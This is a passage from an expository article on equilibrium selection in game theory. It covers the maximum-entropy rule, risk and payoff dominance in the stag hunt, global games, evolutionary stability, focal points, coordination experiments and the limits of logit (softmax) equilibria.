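| **One stag, one hare** | 0 for stag | 3 for hare | −3 |
| **Both hare** | 3 | 3 | −6 |

The three payoffs always add up to 0. The hunters face the same choices as before, so the game has the same three equilibria, and the midpoint of the two pure ones still isn't an equilibrium. The same construction works for Chicken, with or without its copies. So whenever the maximum-entropy rule fails in a two-player general-sum game, it also fails in a three-player zero-sum game. For the same reason, finding an equilibrium of a three-player zero-sum game is at least as hard as finding one of an arbitrary two-player game.

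In the algebra above, the products xᵢyⱼ have moved into the condition for the landowner, whose payoff depends on the combination of the hunters' choices. The two-player proof relies on each player's gain coming from the only other player.

### Games that keep convexity

Uniqueness needs convexity, and some games outside the two-player zero-sum class have it.

In a strictly competitive game, the two players rank any two outcomes in opposite orders, including outcomes that involve chance. Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou proved in 2009 that every such game can be turned into a zero-sum game by changing the units or starting point of one player's payoffs. Neither change affects which strategies are best, so the two games have the same equilibria.

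Adding an amount to a player's payoff that depends only on the other player's action doesn't change anyone's best responses. Suppose two people each decide whether to give the other a present worth 1, and giving doesn't affect the giver's own payoff. Every pair of strategies is then an equilibrium, so the set of equilibria is convex and the maximum-entropy equilibrium is unique. In that equilibrium each person gives with probability 1/2 and has an expected payoff of 1/2, but each person's payoff ranges from 0 to 1 across the equilibria, and both get 1 if both always give. Convexity therefore ensures that the maximum-entropy rule selects a single equilibrium, but both players may do better in another one.

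Zero-sum polymatrix games extend the idea to many players. Each player plays a separate two-player game against each of several others, has to use the same action in all of them, and adds up the payoffs. The payoffs of the whole group always total 0. An action's expected payoff is a sum of terms that each depend on one opponent's strategy, so it contains no products of different opponents' probabilities. Strategies form an equilibrium exactly when we can assign each player a number at least as large as the expected payoff of each of their actions, with the numbers adding up to at most 0. These conditions are linear, so the equilibria form a convex set. The hunters and the landowner fall outside this class because the landowner's payment can't be written as a sum of payoffs from separate games with each hunter.

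Other properties of two-player zero-sum games don't carry over to zero-sum polymatrix games. Suppose one of three players has no stake in the result but decides which of the other two must pay the other 1. This is a zero-sum polymatrix game in which every choice is an equilibrium, so each of the other two players gains 1 in some equilibria and loses 1 in others.

Another class is monotone games, in many of which the players choose quantities instead of picking from a list. Roughly, a game is monotone if, when players shift towards certain choices, those choices do not, on balance, become more attractive. An example is two firms selling the same product at a price that falls in proportion to their total output. The equilibria of a monotone game form a convex set, and J. Ben Rosen showed in 1965 that a strict version of the condition allows only one equilibrium. The road game breaks the condition,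 since keeping left becomes more attractive the more the other driver does it.

Being close to zero-sum is not enough. Lecture slides by Daskalakis (2017) cite a 2014 result of Ruta Mehta that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete even in games that are "almost zero-sum". In these games, the players' total payoffs need not be 0, but the table of totals is a sum of a few tables in which each entry is a number for the row multiplied by a number for the column.

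### The rule in use: pricing algorithms

Researchers still apply the maximum-entropy rule to general-sum games. Li and Wellman use it to compare learning algorithms that negotiate with each other, measuring how much worse each algorithm does against the maximum-entropy equilibrium than a best response would. They prefer a more random equilibrium because it contains more varied opponents, so it rewards algorithms that cope with many kinds of rational play. They acknowledge that the equilibrium is not always unique but note that the rule narrows the choice considerably. This is a reasonable way to choose test opponents, and it does not assume that the equilibrium would occur.

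Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) ask in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* whether pricing algorithms would collude against customers if competing firms chose them rationally. Each of two firms picks one of ten packages, which combine a type of pretrained pricing policy with a speed of further learning. The algorithms then set prices against each other for 10,000 rounds. A collusion index is 0% when the firms' average profit equals the competitive profit and 100% when it equals the monopoly profit.

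When both firms have a unit cost of 1, the study reports two equilibria. In the pure one, both firms choose a package whose policy colluded with its training partner and keeps learning fast, and the index is about 70%. The maximum-entropy equilibrium gives that package a weight of 0.49 and splits the rest among three packages that are harder to exploit, and the index is about 50%.

The index is a rescaled profit, so the firms earn more at the pure equilibrium, just as drivers do better by following a convention than by flipping coins. A regulator who looked only at the maximum-entropy equilibrium would underestimate the collusion that rational firms could sustain. Luo and colleagues avoid this by reporting the index at both equilibria.

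The maximum-entropy rule can also favour collusion. When both firms' costs are 0.8, the pure equilibrium uses a policy that colluded little in training, while the maximum-entropy equilibrium puts more than three quarters of its weight on policies that colluded a lot.

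## Which equilibrium should players choose: the best one or the safest one?

The maximum-entropy rule ranks equilibria only by how random they are, but players in the stag hunt care about their payoffs, which are 4 for hunting stag together, 3 for hunting hare and 0 for hunting stag alone. Harsanyi and Selten's 1988 theory of equilibrium selection uses both payoff dominance and risk dominance.

One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if it gives every player more. Both hunting stag payoff-dominates both hunting hare.

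Risk dominance compares what players lose by departing from each equilibrium. If both hunt stag, a hunter who switches to hare loses 4 − 3 = 1. If both hunt hare, a hunter who switches to stag loses 3 − 0 = 3. The risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the two players' losses. The product is 1 for stag and 9 for hare, so hare is risk-dominant.

In a symmetric game like this one, a simpler test gives the same answer. A hunter who has no idea what the partner will do, and so treats stag and hare as equally likely, expects a payoff of 2 from stag and 3 from hare. Hare would stop being risk-dominant if its payoff were less than 2.

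Many game theorists consider the payoff-dominant equilibrium the obvious choice. Two hunters who could talk would agree on stag, so perhaps they can reach the same conclusion without talking. Van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, reply that this argument comes close to assuming that the players reason as a group. They also describe a bet in which you win $10,000 if a stranger accepts a similar bet and lose $90,000 if the stranger declines. You would both do better if you both accepted than if you both declined, but accepting makes sense only if you are more than 90% sure that the stranger will accept.

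Payoff dominance also depends on payments that don't change anyone's incentives. Suppose a neighbour pays each hunter 5 whenever the *other* hunter goes after hare. If both hunt hare, each now gets 8, while both hunting stag still gives each 4, so both hunting hare becomes the payoff-dominant equilibrium. But a hunter's own choice doesn't affect whether they receive the payment. Each should still hunt stag only if the partner's chance of doing so is above 3/4, so risk dominance is unaffected.

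### Harsanyi and Selten's theory

Harsanyi and Selten ranked payoff dominance first and used risk dominance when payoff dominance did not settle the choice, so their theory selects stag. They knew the case for this ranking was open to question, as van Damme and Carlsson note, and adopted it as part of what they meant by rationality.

Their definition of risk dominance is more general than the product of losses. It describes how players who know that one of two equilibria will occur, but not which, might form their expectations. In the stag hunt it works as follows:

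- **The prior.** An outside observer thinks that each hunter has some belief about the partner's chance of hunting stag, and that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. A hunter picks stag if the belief is above 3/4, so the observer expects stag with probability 1/4 and hare with probability 3/4. Both hunters adopt this forecast of each other.
- **The first reply.** Against the forecast, stag pays 4 × 1/4 = 1 and hare pays 3, so both hunters plan to hunt hare.
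- **The tracing procedure.** The theory now blends two games. In one, each hunter plays against the forecast. In the other, each plays against the partner's actual strategy. The weight on the actual game rises from 0 to 1, and the procedure follows the equilibrium as it changes. Both hunting hare remains an equilibrium throughout, so the procedure ends there.

The product of losses comes from the prior, which gives the partner a 1/4 chance of hunting stag and a 3/4 chance of hunting hare. Matching the partner's choice gains a hunter 1 if the partner hunts stag and 3 if the partner hunts hare. Weighted by their probabilities, these gains are 1/4 and 9/4, a ratio of 1 to 9. Each weighted gain is the hunter's own loss from choosing wrongly times a probability that depends on the partner's loss.

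The uniform prior is the weak point. Van Damme and Carlsson call such thought processes "more or less ad hoc", since nothing in the game implies that all beliefs are equally likely.

Neither criterion favors either of the two conventions in the road game, because they have equal payoffs and equal losses. Harsanyi and Selten's theory doesn't let the names of actions affect the solution, so it selects the coin toss.

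### Would an agreement to hunt stag hold?

Harsanyi later stopped giving payoff dominance priority. In *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information* (Harsanyi, 1995), he measures how strong an incentive each player has to use each strategy, estimates from these measures how probable each equilibrium is, and selects the most probable one. In the stag hunt, this is the risk-dominant equilibrium.

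In *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990), Robert Aumann argued against the idea that talking would lead players to the better equilibrium. His argument applies to a slightly different stag hunt, in which a player who hunts hare gets a higher payoff if the partner hunts stag than if the partner also hunts hare.

| | Stag | Hare |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Stag** | 10, 10 | 0, 9 |
| **Hare** | 9, 0 | 7, 7 |

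Suppose your partner promises to hunt stag. They want you to hunt stag whether or not they mean it. If they hunt stag, your joining them gets them 10 instead of 0, and if they secretly plan to take a hare, your hunting stag gets them 9 instead of 7. They would make the same promise in both cases, so you learn nothing from it. In the original game, a hare is always worth 3, so a hunter who plans to take one gains nothing from a false promise, and the argument doesn't apply.

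*When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997) tested this with 160 volunteers at the University of Manchester. Each person played ten rounds with a different partner each time. Some played the game in the table, with payoffs in hundreds of points, and others played a version in which hare always paid 8. Without communication, most people in both games settled on hare. Pairs reached the stag equilibrium in only 5.5% of rounds in the first game and 2% in the second.

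In other sessions, both players announced their intentions before choosing. When both announced stag, both then chose it in 137 of 148 cases (93%) if hare always paid 8, but in only 32 of 130 cases (25%) in Aumann's kind of game. Stag is also slightly riskier in Aumann's game, where it requires 87.5% confidence in the partner instead of 80%. But that difference had no detectable effect in the sessions without communication, so it probably explains little of the gap.

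Credible promises were not enough to get most players to hunt stag either. In a third game, hare paid 9 if both players chose it and 7 if the partner chose stag, so a player planning to choose hare had no reason to announce stag. Players announced stag only about half the time, and most ended up with hare. Hunting stag together paid only 10, and Clark and colleagues suspect that the extra point was not worth the trouble.

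### Small doubts about the payoffs

The tracing procedure assumes a particular form of uncertainty. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme instead derived the uncertainty from the players' information, in a model called a global game. Suppose the hunters don't know exactly what a hare is worth, and each estimates it separately with a small error. Every value is equally likely beforehand, including values above 4, where hare is the better choice whatever the partner does, and values below 0, where stag is.

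A hunter whose estimate is above 4 takes the hare. A hunter whose estimate is just below 4 does too, because the partner's estimate is about equally likely to be higher or lower, so the chance that the partner takes the hare is about one half or more. Stag then gives at most about 2 on average, while hare gives nearly 4. This makes hare the better choice at slightly lower estimates, and so on. If each estimate can be wrong by up to 0.1, with all errors equally likely, the first round of this reasoning lowers the cutoff from 4 to about 3.85 and the second to about 3.73. The process stops at 2, where stag and hare give the same average payoff to a hunter who thinks the partner is equally likely to choose either.

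The same reasoning, starting from low estimates, shows that hunters with estimates under 2 hunt stag. When a hare is really worth 3 and the errors are small, both estimates are above 2, so both hunters take the hare. The cutoff doesn't depend on how small the errors are, so even very small errors leave only one equilibrium. Carlsson and van Damme (1993) proved in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* that small errors like these select the risk-dominant equilibrium in two-player games with two actions each.

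Few people reason through dozens of steps like these, and Morris and Shin (2000) point out in *Global Games* that they don't need to. Players get the same answer by treating every possible proportion of others choosing an action as equally likely and picking the best reply. Economists have used the method to study bank runs and currency crises, in which each person's best choice depends on how many others pull out.

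With more than two players, this derivation and Harsanyi and Selten's can disagree. Suppose three hunters must all cooperate to catch a stag, and a hare is worth 35% of one hunter's share of it. Hunting stag is then better if the other two both do so with probability above 0.35. Under Harsanyi and Selten's prior, each of the others hunts stag with probability 0.65, so both do with probability 0.42, and stag is the better choice. In the global game, a hunter at the cutoff considers it equally likely that 0, 1 or 2 of the others hunt stag, so both do with probability 1/3, and hare is better. David Frankel, Stephen Morris and Ady Pauzner extended the method to many players and actions in games where a higher action by one player makes higher actions more attractive to the others. The method still selects a single outcome, but which one may depend on the exact form of the errors.

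### Other doubts select other equilibria

The main objection to the global-games argument is that a different kind of doubt can lead to the other equilibrium. Weinstein and Yildiz illustrate this in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements* with a version of Ariel Rubinstein's 1989 e-mail game. With its payoffs rescaled, their version is a stag hunt in which a share of the stag is worth 5 and a hare 3, so hunting hare is still risk-dominant.

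The hares have a one-half chance of being diseased, in which case a hunter who chases one loses 1 and hunting stag is better whatever the partner does. Only the first hunter learns whether the hares are diseased. If they are healthy, the first hunter's computer sends a message to the second hunter's computer, and the two computers automatically reply to each other until a message gets lost. Each message has a one-half chance of getting lost.

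If the hares are diseased, the first hunter hunts stag. A second hunter who receives no message concludes that the hares are diseased with probability 2/3 and that a message got lost with probability 1/3. Hunting stag therefore has an expected payoff of at least 5 × 2/3 ≈ 3.33, far more than hunting hare. If the first hunter's computer sent a message and got no reply, then with probability 2/3 the message never arrived and the partner hunts stag. Stag again has an expected payoff of at least 3.33, compared with 3 for hare. The odds are the same at every later step, so both hunters hunt stag no matter how many messages arrive.

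After twenty messages, both hunters know that a hare is worth 3, each knows that the other knows, and so on through many levels. This is almost the ordinary stag hunt, but stag is now the only rational choice. If a hare might instead have been worth 7, the same reasoning would lead both to take the hare. Weinstein and Yildiz prove more generally that if players could have any payoffs, then for any action that rational players might take, some tiny change in their beliefs makes it the only rational one.

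Shared information can have a similar effect. In an example that Weinstein and Yildiz take from Morris and Shin, both hunters hear the same public forecast of a hare's worth and then make much more accurate private estimates. The forecast can still determine what they hunt, because each knows that the other has heard it. With the payoffs of the original stag hunt, a forecast below about 1.5 makes both hunt stag even if a hare is really worth 3.

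These examples require unusual circumstances. The forecast has to be badly wrong, and in the e-mail game the hunters start out thinking there is an even chance that the hares are diseased. Kajii and Morris showed in 1997 that if the players must be nearly certain of the payoffs from the start, small doubts can make the risk-dominant outcome the only one, but cannot do the same for the other outcome. Penta (2013) adds that allowing for any payoffs is often too demanding a test. So risk dominance has good support when two players begin with good information and make separate small errors about a common fact, but much less when they start with different beliefs.

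Players' doubts do not select an equilibrium when they concern separate, independent facts. Van Damme and Carlsson consider hunters who each have a small, independent chance of finding an exceptionally good hare. If that chance is 1%, a hunter who has not found one expects 3.96 from stag when the partner plans to hunt stag unless they find one. Hunting stag therefore remains an equilibrium, as does hunting hare.

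### Rare mistakes in a population

Players can also reach the risk-dominant equilibrium without sophisticated reasoning. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) models a population whose members adjust to what others are doing but occasionally make random changes, called mutations. In *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993), people respond to incomplete information about past play and sometimes make mistakes. As mutations or mistakes become very rare, the population usually spends almost all its time at one equilibrium, which Young calls stochastically stable.

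Take 20 hunters, each of whom plays the stag hunt with all the others in every period. Each chooses the best reply to what the others did in the previous period. If all of them hunt stag, five simultaneous mistakes are enough to send the population to hare, because the remaining stag hunters then see only 14 of 19 others hunting stag, which is less than 3/4. If all of them hunt hare, it takes 16 simultaneous mistakes to send the population to stag. When mistakes are rare, 16 at once are far less probable than five at once, so the population is nearly always hunting hare. (Letting errors in individual choices shrink gradually, the subject of the next section, also favours risk dominance in such games.)

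Stochastic stability predicts behavior in the long run, which can be very long. If each hunter makes a mistake 1% of the time, a population that starts with stag will keep hunting stag for about 700,000 periods on average, and larger populations take even longer to switch. For a group that has hunted together for ten years, history therefore matters more than stochastic stability.

Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, question the assumption that mistakes are equally common whatever the population is playing. In their example, two players get 8 each if both choose action 1 and 6 each if both choose action 2. If they choose differently, the one who chose 1 gets 0 and the other gets 4. With a constant mutation rate, the population ends up at action 2, which is risk-dominant. But if mutations are experiments, people who already get 8 have little reason to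 experiment.

Suppose the mutation rate is ε when most people choose action 2 and ε to the power a when most choose action 1. In a large population, the prediction reverses if a is greater than 3/2. If ε is 1%, people who already have the best outcome would have to mutate at a rate below 0.1%, which is plausible. In the stag hunt, a would have to be greater than 3, so the rate would have to be below one in a million. The objection is therefore much stronger when the equilibria are close in risk than when one is far safer.

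Bergin and Lipman also prove that any long-run prediction possible without mutations is the approximate result of some set of small mutation rates. Changing which equilibria survive requires the rates to shrink at different speeds in different situations, so halving the rate in some of them isn't enough. Predicting which equilibrium people reach would therefore first require a theory of why they make mistakes.

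### Focal points

Everything so far uses only the payoffs. Thomas Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), drew attention to features that a payoff table leaves out. According to the Nobel committee's background paper for the 2005 prize, which Schelling shared with Aumann, he wanted game theory to move beyond zero-sum games because nearly all decisions involving several people mix conflicting and common interests.

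Schelling asked students where and when they would try to meet a stranger in New York if the two could not communicate. The most common answer was the information booth at Grand Central Terminal at noon. Any other place and time would work as well if both chose it, but this one stands out. In another question, two people each write down a claim to a share of $100 and get it only if the claims total $100 or less. Any split is an equilibrium, and 36 of 40 people claimed $50. Solutions that stand out in this way are called focal points.

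Judith Mehta and colleagues later asked such questions in controlled conditions. People who were just asked to name a year often gave the year of their birth. Those paid for matching a partner's answer looked for a year that would seem obvious to someone else, and most named 1990, the year of the experiment.

Names matter in the road game for the same reason. *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) compares it with a game in which two drivers meet at an intersection and one should go while the other stops. Swapping the names of one driver's actions turns either game into the other, so a standard analysis treats them as the same. But a population of drivers can adopt the rule "keep left", while the rule "go" would make drivers crash whenever they met at an intersection. Without some way to tell the drivers apart, half the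 population ends up going and half stopping.

Players can use a focal point to choose between conventions that payoff dominance and risk dominance leave tied. Focal points are hard to predict because nobody has a formula for what stands out, and it varies with place, time and the people involved. A payoff-dominant equilibrium may itself be a focal point if both players notice that it is best for everyone and expect each other to act on it.

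### What people choose in experiments

The best-known experiments are in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990). In groups of 14 to 16, students at Texas A&M University each chose an effort level from 1 to 7. According to Crawford, each player received $0.60, plus $0.20 times the lowest effort in the group, minus $0.10 times their own effort. The table shows a player's payoffs for three of the seven levels.

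| Own effort | Group's lowest is 7 | Group's lowest is 4 | Group's lowest is 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **7** | $1.30 | $0.70 | $0.10 |
| **4** | – | $1.00 | $0.40 |
| **1** | – | – | $0.70 |

The players are in equilibrium whenever they all choose the same one of the seven effort levels, and equilibria with higher effort are better for everyone. Payoff dominance therefore selects 7. But if even one cautious player chooses a lower level, everyone else's extra effort is wasted.

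The students' choices varied widely at first, but by the tenth round 72% were choosing the lowest effort, 1. The experimenters then made effort free, so that choosing the highest effort, 7, could never hurt. 84% of students chose 7 immediately, and 96% did by the fifth round, which suggests they understood the rules. When the original costs returned, 84% were choosing 1 within five rounds.

In pairs that stayed together, 90% of players reached the highest effort within seven rounds. When players faced the same payoffs but changed partners every round, their choices drifted without a clear trend.

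Risk dominance accounts for much of this pattern. In a pair, a player loses $0.60 by moving from 7 to 1 while the partner stays at 7, and also by moving from 1 to 7 while the partner stays at 1. The products of losses are equal, so neither equilibrium risk-dominates the other, and pairs of strangers showed no clear trend. In a group of 15, a player who chooses 7 instead of 1 earns more on average only if there is a better than even chance that all 14 others will choose 7. If they choose independently, each must be about 95% likely to do so. Fixed pairs did better than this reasoning predicts, probably because a player could choose a high effort for a few rounds to encourage the partner.

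In related experiments by the same team, payoffs depended on the group's median effort instead of its lowest. With few exceptions, groups of nine converged on the first-round median, even though they would all have earned more at a higher level. That median seems to have acted as a focal point.

Other results fit neither criterion. *Why Do Experimental Subjects Choose an Equilibrium which Is Neither Payoff Nor Risk Dominant?* studied a game in which one equilibrium was both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant, yet only half the participants chose its strategy.

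Reviewers disagree about how often people fail to reach the best equilibrium. Colin Camerer concluded in 2003 that such failures are common, while others argue that they are the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it. The results depend heavily on which games experimenters pick. Fifteen strangers who all lose if one of them is cautious face a much harder problem than two people who meet repeatedly, and most groups outside the laboratory can also talk, watch each other and remember what happened last time.

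## What is selected when players' errors shrink to zero?

The mutations that move a population from stag to hare are random, so a mistake that loses a lot of payoff is as likely as one that loses little. In 1995, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey proposed a model in which players make a mistake less often the more payoff it loses. When the errors are tiny, an equilibrium of their model is close to a Nash equilibrium, so we can select a Nash equilibrium by following the model's equilibrium as the errors shrink to zero. In a two-player zero-sum game, this selects the maximum-entropy equilibrium. In the stag hunt, it selects the equilibrium where both players hunt hare, unless the list of actions contains several versions of hunting stag.

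### The logit equilibrium

Suppose a player's n actions have expected payoffs u₁, …, uₙ. Under the logit rule, the player chooses action i with probability

pᵢ = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ).

Computer scientists call this formula softmax. The positive number τ, called the temperature, sets how error-prone the player is. The odds of action i against action j are exp((uᵢ − uⱼ)/τ), so they depend on the payoff difference divided by the temperature. At a temperature of 1, a hunter who expects a payoff of 2 from stag and 3 from hare picks hare 73% of the time. At 0.1, the odds of picking hare are about 22,000 to 1. At a very high temperature, the hunter picks each almost equally often.

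In a logit equilibrium, every player follows this rule and knows how often the others choose each action. It is the most common form of quantal response equilibrium.

Logit errors have the same effect as a taste for randomness. A player who makes them behaves exactly like an error-free player who earns, on top of the usual payoff, τ times the entropy of their own strategy. To see this, let Z be the sum in the denominator. The formula then gives uᵢ = τ ln pᵢ + τ ln Z, and for any strategy x,

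Σᵢ xᵢuᵢ + τH(x) = τ ln Z − τ Σᵢ xᵢ ln(xᵢ/pᵢ).

The last sum is the relative entropy of x with respect to p, which is zero when x = p and positive otherwise. The logit strategy p is therefore the only one that maximizes payoff plus τ times entropy. *Approximating Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games via Stochastic Optimization* (Gemp, Marris and Piliouras, 2023) uses this equivalence for games with any number of players, and *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria* (2022) uses it as a definition.

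The equivalence also limits how much payoff a player loses through errors. Entropy lies between 0 and ln n, so no strategy can beat p by more than τ ln n, a bound that *DICE* (2026), a paper on coordinating language models, derives in the same way. With two actions and a temperature of 0.1, a player loses at most 0.07. The bound goes to zero with the temperature, so any limit of logit equilibria as τ goes to zero is a Nash equilibrium. *Logit Equilibrium as an Approximation of Nash Equilibrium* (2019) credits this result to McKelvey and Palfrey.

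### The zero-sum limit

Write A(x, y) for the row player's expected payoff in a two-player zero-sum game. With logit errors, the row player maximizes A(x, y) + τH(x) and the column player minimizes A(x, y) − τH(y). Neither can change the other's entropy, so including both terms for both players affects nobody's choice. The players are therefore playing a zero-sum game in which the row player's payoff is

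F(x, y) = A(x, y) + τH(x) − τH(y).

This game has only one equilibrium. Suppose that (x, y) and (x′, y′) are both equilibria. Then

F(x, y) ≥ F(x′, y) ≥ F(x′, y′) ≥ F(x, y′) ≥ F(x, y).

The first and third inequalities hold because the row player cannot gain by switching strategies, and the other two because the column player cannot. The chain starts and ends with the same number, so all its terms are equal, and x′ does as well as x against y. With an entropy bonus, the row player has only one best response to y, so x′ = x. The same reasoning gives y′ = y. Cen, Wei and Chi (2021), in *Fast Policy Extragradient Methods for Competitive Games with Entropy Regularization*, note that the equilibrium is unique at every positive temperature, even if the original game has many Nash equilibria.

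Now compare the logit equilibrium (x, y) with any Nash equilibrium (x\*, y\*) of the original game, whose value is v. The row player does not gain by switching to x\*, and the column player does not gain by switching to y\*:

- A(x, y) + τH(x) ≥ A(x\*, y) + τH(x\*)
- A(x, y) − τH(y) ≤ A(x, y\*) − τH(y\*).

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

τ[H(x) + H(y)] ≥ A(x\*, y) − A(x, y\*) + τ[H(x\*) + H(y\*)].

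The optimal strategy x\* earns at least v against anything, and y\* concedes at most v to anything, so A(x\*, y) − A(x, y\*) is at least 0. Dividing by τ,

H(x) + H(y) ≥ H(x\*) + H(y\*).

At every temperature, the logit equilibrium therefore has at least as much entropy as any Nash equilibrium. As the temperature falls to zero, every limit point of the logit equilibria is a Nash equilibrium, and by continuity it also has at least as much entropy as any other. Only one Nash equilibrium has this property, so the logit equilibria converge to it.

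In the earlier example with three agents, A and B draw, A beats C by 2 and B beats C by 1. In the logit equilibrium, both players use the same strategy, which changes with temperature as follows.

| Temperature | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **1** | 0.473 | 0.429 | 0.098 |
| **0.5** | 0.500 | 0.477 | 0.024 |
| **0.2** | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.000 |

A does better than B only when the opponent picks C by mistake. The probability of that mistake shrinks much faster than the temperature, so A and B become equally likely to be played.

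The limit is the same even if one player is more error-prone than the other. If the column player's temperature is always c times the row player's, the same steps show that the limit maximizes H(x) + cH(y) over the equilibria. In a zero-sum game, any optimal strategy for one player forms an equilibrium with any optimal strategy for the other, so this sum is greatest when each player uses their own highest-entropy optimal strategy.

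The result also extends to zero-sum polymatrix games, where each player plays separate two-player games against several others. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* (2026) states that their logit equilibrium is unique at every positive temperature. The entropy comparison also holds for these games. If each player in turn switches alone from x to x\*, the sum of the payoffs they get is the negative of the sum for switches from x\* to x, because payoffs come from pairs and always total 0. The second sum cannot be positive because x\* is an equilibrium, so the first cannot be negative.

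According to *Which Nash Equilibrium?*, Weed showed in 2018 that if we add an entropy bonus to a linear program and shrink the bonus to zero, the result approaches the optimal solution with the highest entropy. A zero-sum game given as a payoff table can be solved as a linear program, so the paper treats the maximum-entropy equilibrium as the expected limit there. The corresponding claim for solvers of games with several moves, such as poker, is only a conjecture in the paper.

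### Does this justify using entropy?

Players who make small logit errors end up near the maximum-entropy equilibrium without trying to be random. This limit result gives a reason, missing from the uniqueness proof, to maximize entropy rather than, say, minimize the sum of squared probabilities.

This reason for selecting the maximum-entropy equilibrium depends on the assumption that errors follow the logit rule. The comparison above also works if entropy is replaced by any other continuous, strictly concave function. For example, if players' errors were equivalent to a penalty on the sum of squared probabilities, their play would approach the equilibrium with the smallest such sum as the errors shrank to zero.

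The errors could also favour some actions over others. Suppose the column player in the game with a pass would choose heads, tails and pass with probabilities 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 if payoffs did not matter. In the logit equilibrium with this bias, the column player uses those probabilities at every temperature, instead of 1/3 each.

The result also doesn't answer the objection about weakly dominated actions. In the earlier game, top is never worse than bottom for the row player, and it is better when the column player plays right. The row player's log-odds of choosing top are the probability of right divided by τ. That probability shrinks roughly like exp(−1/(2τ)), much faster than τ, so the log-odds go to zero. The row player chooses top 61% of the time at a temperature of 0.5, 51% at 0.1, and half the time in the limit, even though the column player's mistakes make top the better choice at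 every positive temperature.

### Following the path in the stag hunt

General-sum games can have several logit equilibria at the same temperature. In the stag hunt, let s be the probability that a hunter chooses stag. Both hunters must have the same s, because if one chose stag more often, the other would have the stronger reason to choose it. The payoffs are 4s for stag and 3 for hare, so

ln(s/(1 − s)) = (4s − 3)/τ.

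At an infinite temperature, s is 1/2. Against such a partner, stag pays 1 less than hare, so s falls as the temperature does.

| Temperature | Probability of stag |
| --- | --- |
| **Infinite** | 0.5 |
| **3.45** | 0.4 |
| **2.12** | 0.3 |
| **1.59** | 0.2 |
| **1.18** | 0.1 |
| **0.64** | 0.01 |

The path ends with both hunters choosing hare. It cannot turn towards stag, because for s between 1/2 and 3/4 the left side of the equation is positive and the right side is negative, so no temperature satisfies it.

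Below a temperature of about 0.28, two more logit equilibria appear. At 0.2, they have s ≈ 0.83 and s ≈ 0.99. As the temperature falls further, the first approaches the mixed Nash equilibrium at 3/4 and the second approaches the equilibrium where both players hunt stag. All three Nash equilibria of the stag hunt are therefore limits of logit equilibria, so letting errors shrink to zero does not by itself select one.

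Small errors do eliminate some fragile equilibria. In the earlier game, two players get 1 if both choose A and 0 otherwise. A is better whenever the other player has any chance of choosing it, so in every logit equilibrium each player chooses A more than half the time. The equilibrium in which both choose B is therefore never a limit of logit equilibria as errors shrink to zero.

McKelvey and Palfrey chose among the limits by starting from uniformly random play. They proved that in almost all games a single path leads from there to one Nash equilibrium, the limiting logit equilibrium (reported in Gemp, Bachrach and colleagues, 2021, *Sample-based Approximation of Nash in Large Many-Player Games via Gradient Descent*). In a symmetric game with two actions and two pure equilibria, the path leads to the risk-dominant action, the one that does better against a partner who chooses each action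 with equal probability.

The road game is an exception to "almost all". Both drivers tossing a coin is a logit equilibrium at every temperature. As the temperature falls to 1/2, the path forks into three branches. One stays at the coin toss, and the other two lead towards the conventions. Because the game is symmetric, there is no reason to follow either of the branches that lead to a convention.

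### Copies of an action can reverse the result

Suppose each hunter can go after the stag with a spear, a bow, a net or a snare, and all four work equally well. Nothing that matters has changed, but uniform play now gives stag a total probability of 4/5, which is above the threshold of 3/4. The equation becomes

ln(s/(1 − s)) = ln 4 + (4s − 3)/τ.

At the start, the payoff is 3.2 for stag and 3 for hare, so s rises as the temperature falls. It reaches 0.85 at a temperature of 1.15, 0.9 at 0.74 and 0.99 at 0.30, and the path ends with both hunters choosing stag. With only two versions of stag, s starts at 2/3 and the path still ends with both hunters choosing hare.

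The path also switches to stag when only one hunter has twelve versions of it and the other has one. Copies cannot change either player's equilibrium payoff in a zero-sum game, but here they raise both hunters' payoffs from 3 to 4.

The logit rule itself is sensitive to copies of an option. *Large Scale Learning of Agent Rationality in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2019) gives a standard example in which a commuter who is indifferent between a car and a bus takes each half the time. If the bus company paints half its buses another colour, the car should still get 1/2 and each bus colour 1/4, but the logit rule treats the colours as separate options and gives the car and each bus colour 1/3. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* identifies the same problem in uniform play, where the path starts, and replaces it with a starting point that copies don't affect.

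Even without duplicate actions, the modeler has to decide what counts as a separate action. An economist may treat four ways of hunting stag as one action while the hunters see four, and the selected equilibrium depends on which count the model uses.

### Units and the form of the errors

The path also depends on the units of each player's payoffs. Suppose two firms profit only if they adopt the same technical standard.

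| | Red | Blue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Red** | 100, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Blue** | 0, 0 | 32, 32 |

Blue is risk-dominant, since the product of the firms' losses from departing alone is 32 × 32 = 1,024, compared with 100 for Red. But the logit path leads to Red. At a temperature of 20, the first firm chooses Red 75% of the time and the second 41%. At 10, they choose it 97% and 50% of the time. The first firm has more at stake, so its errors shrink sooner. It settles on Red while the second firm is still choosing Red and Blue about equally often, and Red then becomes the second firm's better choice.

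If we count the first firm's profits in tens, its payoffs become 10 and 3.2, and the path leads to Blue. The firms' incentives, the Nash equilibria and the risk-dominant equilibrium do not change.

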